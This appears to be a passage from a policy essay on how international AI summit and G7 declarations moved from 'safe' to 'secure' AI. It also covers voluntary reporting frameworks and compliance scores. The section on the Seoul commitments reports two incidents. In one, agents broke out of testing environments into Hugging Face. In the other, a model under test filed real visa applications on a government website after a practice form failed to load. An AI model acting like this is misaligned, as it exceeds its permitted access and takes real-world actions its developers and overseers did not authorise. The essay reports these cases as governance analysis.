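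Macron said in Paris that people will not use what they do not trust. He wanted less red tape, but argued that AI needs some regulation to keep the public from rejecting it as unreliable. "We need a trustworthy AI," he said, according to Hallam's report. Kratsios later conceded much of this in New Delhi, naming lack of trust as one of two main limits on American adoption and describing policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest as "necessary to earn the public's trust in AI". The nuclear comparison also supports Macron at least as well as Kratsios, because accidents did much to turn people against nuclear power. Kraus likewise cites Chernobyl as a reason for basic safeguards.

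A further difficulty is that Vance's examples of harmful regulation are binding European laws, whereas start-ups have no legal duty to comply with a summit declaration. The complaint about incumbents is stronger. The groups that wrote to Sunak in 2023 had made a similar one, but they objected to the companies' influence over the rules, not to having rules. By June 2026, when the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, it evidently thought that at least some of the dangers were real.

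### Two refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain both declined to endorse the Paris statement, apparently for different reasons. The American government gave no formal explanation, according to the Law Gazette, so Vance's speech is the best guide to its thinking. The British government said the statement had too little in it.

On the day, Downing Street said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The fullest official account is a letter from a government minister to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). According to the letter, Britain agreed with much of the statement and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. But it found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought the drafters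 had avoided "harder questions around national security". The letter adds that the government still intended to legislate on AI.

Not everyone believed this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Many commentators supposed Britain was following Washington to avoid tariffs, but a spokesperson denied it, saying "This isn't about the US". The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* treats the tariff explanation as a little too convenient and looks for causes in domestic politics instead. After the refusal, the government delayed its AI bill indefinitely.

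Britain's later conduct casts doubt on its stated reasons. In February 2026 it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has no more on global governance than the Paris statement and only a few lines on security. The United States endorsed it too. Perhaps both governments had decided that the declaration contained too little to justify a dispute with the host.

### Promises that bind no one

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, called the New Delhi declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". Kak took the signature of the United States, which had refused to sign in Paris, as evidence that the agenda was "AI-industry approved" (quoted in Free Malaysia Today, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI*, 2026). But China and Iran also endorsed the text, so the signatures may show only that it imposed no obligations.

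The criticism also covers the safety summits. In the essay that Kak co-wrote before New Delhi, Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that Bletchley and Seoul won praise for producing agreement on risks and promises from companies, but argue that such voluntary arrangements "can create the illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. On this account, a declaration can do harm by making binding law seem less urgent. Deshmukh and colleagues also agree with those who wanted a wider agenda that the promises covered too narrow a range of future risks, but they have no more faith in the wider promises.

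Reporters Without Borders' *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* is less dismissive. The press freedom group welcomed the Paris statement's mention of harm to the integrity of information, which the Seoul Declaration had left out, but its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, wanted the text to be "more than just a principled petition". The group asked for laws that would make AI developers liable when their products damage people's access to reliable information, require them to pay for the journalism they use, and impose criminal penalties for deepfakes intended to manipulate. Amnesty International said the New Delhi summit had done nothing concrete to halt predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare decisions, according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026).

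The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, told AFP that the New Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that having any commitments mattered most, because countries could build on them to reach binding ones. The Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) treats vagueness as necessary to get 89 parties to agree. Russell's argument depends on governments going on to make binding commitments. Few had done so by the time of New Delhi, and the summit texts had not become more specific since Bletchley.

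Some critics object to the word "trustworthy". The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the EU's expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, in an article partly reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He still thought the group's guidelines were the best in the world on the subject. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, defines trust as a relationship between peers, in which one believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do, and argues that software is not a peer. Bryson wants developers to build AI so that people can establish who is at fault when it goes wrong, which would remove the need for trust. This is a serious objection to "trustworthy" as a moral compliment, but it has less force against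 the OECD's use of the word as a label for systems that meet certain standards. A vague label is also useful in diplomacy, because rivals who disagree about its meaning can sign the same text and give it content later, although later drafters can also remove content. The UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution was broad enough to work in this way.

### Where the views part

The commentators disagree first about what caused the change. Kraus attributes much of it to the Trump administration, along with commercial and geopolitical pressures that began earlier. Shamir and Khullar suspect that the speed of AI progress itself drove governments to compete. Those who welcomed the Paris agenda see it as a deliberate correction of Bletchley's. Deshmukh and colleagues say summit agendas change to suit whichever states and companies have influence at the time.

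They also disagree about whether the wording affects what governments and companies do. Kratsios and Kak want opposite things, but both think the new language changed little, Kratsios because the fear remained and Kak because the companies were as free as before. Kraus must assume that the earlier texts helped governments to cooperate, because Kraus regards losing them as a gamble. If Kak is right, the word "safe" was never protecting anyone, and governments gave up very little when they dropped it.

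## What caused the change, and whether the words affected conduct

Without the negotiating drafts of the Kananaskis and New Delhi texts, which would show who wanted "safe" removed, the best evidence on causes is the order of events. That order points to two changes. Between late 2023 and early 2025, mostly before Donald Trump returned to office, the summits moved away from safety as their main subject. The word "safe" was dropped later, from texts that the Trump administration endorsed.

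### The turn before Trump

Kraus names the Trump administration as the main force behind the shift, along with geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's commercial success. Yet some of the article's best evidence concerns France, which changed its position about a year before the American election. In late 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, though it had itself proposed extending the Act to such models only 18 months earlier. The three governments argued in a joint paper that companies should regulate themselves so that Europeans could compete in the "global race of AI".

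In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the French AI start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and Macron's former secretary of state for digital affairs, warned in 2023 that the cost of complying with the Act "could kill Mistral". France also began planning the Paris summit well before Trump's election.

Kraus infers that lobbying, by Mistral and by much richer companies, probably helped to move the international debate away from risk. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Stronger evidence would include records of meetings or a comparison of companies' proposed wording with the final texts. Governments also had their own reasons. Kraus cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China 15%, so a French government that wanted a national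 champion may not have needed much persuading.

The Seoul Declaration of May 2024, in which leaders put innovation and inclusivity beside safety, is further evidence that the change began while Joe Biden was president. The Paris agenda went further in the same direction, and the French had started work on it before he left office.

### What Washington added

American pressure explains the later change better. In February 2025 Trump issued an order threatening tariffs and other measures against foreign digital taxes and rules that hurt American companies. Kraus suggests that governments hoping to calm relations with Washington became less willing to push AI policies it disliked. Some Republicans also suspected that "AI safety" was a cover for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with "Biden-era censorship",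 and the administration complained in its AI Action Plan of vague "codes of conduct" that serve "cultural agendas".

The signatures fit this account. Of the summit and G7 texts agreed after Trump's return, only the Paris statement called for AI to be "safe", and the United States did not sign it. The United States did endorse the Kananaskis and New Delhi texts, which called for "secure" AI instead. But three texts are too few to prove that Washington objected to the word "safe". Britain also refused to sign in Paris, complained that the statement neglected national security, and soon afterwards put "Security" in the name of its AI institute. Britain may therefore have preferred "secure" as much as the United States did.

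*G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) counts the AI commitments made at two G7 summits that Trump attended, both under Canadian presidencies. At Charlevoix in 2018, the leaders made 24, of which Kirton classes 21 as dealing with risks. At Kananaskis in 2025, they made 47, of which only eight recognised any risk. Since Trump attended both summits, his presence alone does not seem to explain the shift. Kirton, who directs the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, presents the shift as deliberate and credits Canada with designing the Kananaskis summit, with Trump "fully on board".

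The category of risk is broad here, though. Of the 23 commitments that Kirton lists from Charlevoix's statement on AI, only three mention safety. Many of the others concern privacy, retraining workers or including women in AI development. Eight of the 24 Charlevoix commitments promoted gender equality, compared with one at Kananaskis. By 2025 the administration was treating diversity policy as a form of ideological bias, so Trump no longer brought the same views to the negotiations. The comparison shows that he could accept a text about risks in 2018, but not what American negotiators asked for seven years later.

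Attention to danger then returned under the same administration. In *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, Kirton (2026) describes two shocks before the Évian summit. Anthropic's Mythos model exposed weaknesses in the cybersecurity of governments and companies, and Trump then issued an order on foreign access. According to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Anthropic responded to the order by shutting down two models worldwide without notice. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then joined G7 leaders for a session on access to frontier models and threats to national security. Bitter adds that leading AI companies from every G7 country attended, reflecting the other members' wish to depend less on the United States.

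The change of US administration explains the missing word better than it explains the rise and fall of safety as a subject. If the US president determined how much governments worried about AI, the developments of 2026 should not have happened. Shamir and Khullar had suspected that fast progress drives governments to compete, and by the Évian summit it had evidently begun to frighten them as well.

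### What organisations report about themselves

To find out whether the words affected conduct, one would need independently checked records of what companies did before and after they made their promises, and of how similar companies that made no promises behaved. The Hiroshima reporting framework is the closest thing to such a record, but organisations write their own reports, and the OECD publishes them without verifying them.

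The OECD launched the framework in February 2025 after a pilot with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by CAIDP, a civil society group that supports the process. The original version had 39 questions in seven sections, which together covered the code's eleven actions. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says the OECD wanted organisations to explain their methods and describe how they govern AI, not just answer yes or no.

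Organisations published 25 reports in 2025 and submitted another 31 between June and September 2026 (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, *Inside AI risk management*, 2026). Some organisations reported in both rounds, so adding the two figures would overstate the number of participants. Participants range from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to a preparatory school in South Korea. Bogen and colleagues counted nine Japanese and seven American organisations among the first 24. Few of the organisations that build or use advanced AI have taken part, but those that have include several of the companies whose conduct matters most.

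The OECD viewed the first 20 reports favourably, saying in its press release that leading developers were taking "significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure" (OECD (2025)). According to an accompanying blog post, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, many organisations reported red-teaming, and developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger companies were trying out watermarks and other ways of marking AI-generated content, but few organisations had adopted them. A small number were looking at the security problems of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability).

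Bogen and colleagues were less impressed after reading 24 reports, surveying 110 people and interviewing others. Most answers were general and hard to verify. Organisations described red-teaming but seldom gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. These weaknesses were partly due to the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" Some of the developers under the most public scrutiny gave less detail than smaller firms and referred readers to their own published policies instead. About half of the people surveyed had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

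The reports were also hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one wrote mainly about models. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps, and participants told the OECD that they strongly opposed any ranking. Without closer comparison, the reports are much less useful for learning whether the code changed conduct, because a company that improved its safety work could look much the same on paper as one that merely described its existing work well.

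The OECD's 2026 revision dealt with some of these problems. Several questions now combine tick boxes with written answers, which makes it easier to count how many organisations report a practice. The new version is simpler for small firms and also covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach.

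The wording around the framework changed too. At the launch in 2025, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, said companies could demonstrate their "focus on safety, accountability, and transparency" and so contribute to responsible AI (OECD (2025)). When the revised version appeared, the deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, used nearly the same sentence, with "security" in place of "safety" and the adoption of AI in place of responsible development (OECD (2026)). But in this case the change in wording did not narrow what organisations had to report. The seven themes remained, and the questions about agents added more on human control. One very small firm reported checking what each AI tool "could do without human action".

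Governments still joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, through which countries support the G7's work. The group began with 49 countries and regions in May 2024, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, and had 66 by March 2026, according to CAIDP. CAIDP nevertheless wants G7 governments to turn the voluntary principles into enforceable law.

### The Seoul commitments and two failures of control

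The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more specific than anything in the Seoul leaders' declaration. Companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, so outsiders can check whether a framework exists more easily than whether it is strict enough.

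The thresholds that developers described in their Hiroshima reports are some evidence that they kept the procedural part of this promise, but they do not show that the promise caused the practice. Anthropic had published a policy with capability thresholds in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. The commitments described what such a company was already doing, although they may have pushed slower companies to follow.

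Having procedures did not prevent failures. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes agents that broke out of testing environments and into other companies' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Investigators identified lessons for building safer systems, but their inquiries were voluntary and limited in scope, and left important questions unanswered. California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

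Anthropic had a smaller failure of the same kind. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a model it was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic reported the matter to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

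It is hard to say whether either incident broke the letter of the Seoul commitments, because that depends on how each company defined severe risk, but both certainly fell short of the commitments' purpose. Both also involved AI acting outside the limits its developers had set. That danger is close to the problem of control that worried governments at Bletchley, and it persisted after later G7 texts stopped mentioning it.

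In the American case, the government's vocabulary was a poor guide to its conduct. The White House's new task force on AI said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. The day after the task force's first formal meeting, Hoefer reports, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training. Three years earlier, the Hiroshima code had asked companies to share information about incidents. The administration disliked talk of safety but took up much the same idea after the incidents had happened, which suggests that events influenced it more than any declaration had.

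### High marks for promises about adoption

The G7 Research Group also scores how well governments keep their summit promises. According to Kirton, members averaged 91% on the AI, quantum and digital commitments from Kananaskis, and the United States scored 84%. These scores are higher than one might expect if declarations were empty, as Kak argued the New Delhi one was.

A compliance score measures only how well governments kept their promises. At Kananaskis they mostly promised to spread AI through businesses and public services, supply it with energy and develop quantum technology. A government can keep all of those promises without making any AI system safer, and it might even add to the risks if AI is adopted faster than it is tested. The scores also don't cover the companies that build the models. Governments tend to promise at summits what they already intend to do, so a high score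 does not show that the summit made them do it.

The earlier record has similar limits. In the 2025 paper, which accompanied a lunch organised partly by Amazon Web Services, Kirton gives average compliance on AI since 2018 as 92% and concludes that what leaders promise together "their governments then do back home". The average rests on four commitments. The Charlevoix commitment, on retraining workers, scored 75%. At Biarritz in 2019, leaders promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", which scored 100% and would have been difficult to break. Six months later, Kirton put compliance with the commitments of 2018 and 2025 at 74%, without explaining how this fits with the higher figures. A better test of compliance on safety would score a promise that is hard to keep, such as delaying a model until it passes an outside evaluation.

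### New names for the safety institutes

Governments also took "safety" out of the names of the bodies they had set up to test AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute after the Paris summit. Months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their international network, which the United States announced in late 2024, has also dropped the word. The G7 digital ministers call it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in their May 2026 declaration.

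When the British institute changed its name, its work also changed, but only to a limited extent. It decided not to focus on bias, a part of the wider meaning of safety that the OECD had listed under fairness. Its warning in November 2026 about current safety methods shows that it still worked on the dangers that Bletchley had connected to catastrophic harm. Its work is therefore arguably closer now to the Bletchley Declaration's passages on frontier AI than its original plans were.

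The American institute, which once stood for cooperation on safety, gained a task unrelated to testing models. Kraus quotes its new mission to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The new task does not show that the institute's scientists test models less carefully, and their budgets and published evaluations would be better evidence of that than the institute's name. But it does give other governments a reason to wonder whose interests the institute serves when it proposes common standards.

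The network seems to have changed least. Several institutes were still testing models together in 2025, according to Kraus, and the network's new name describes that work fairly accurately. The G7 ministers wanted its members to join discussions on making risk assessments easier to compare, a task that would also have suited the network under its old name.

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), though some still use the old term. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose topic page on AI is now headed *Super intelligence* (2017). The page still lists the agency's AI Risk Management Framework and a project on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". The framework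 has kept its name, but the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended removing misinformation, diversity and climate change from its contents, as Kraus notes.
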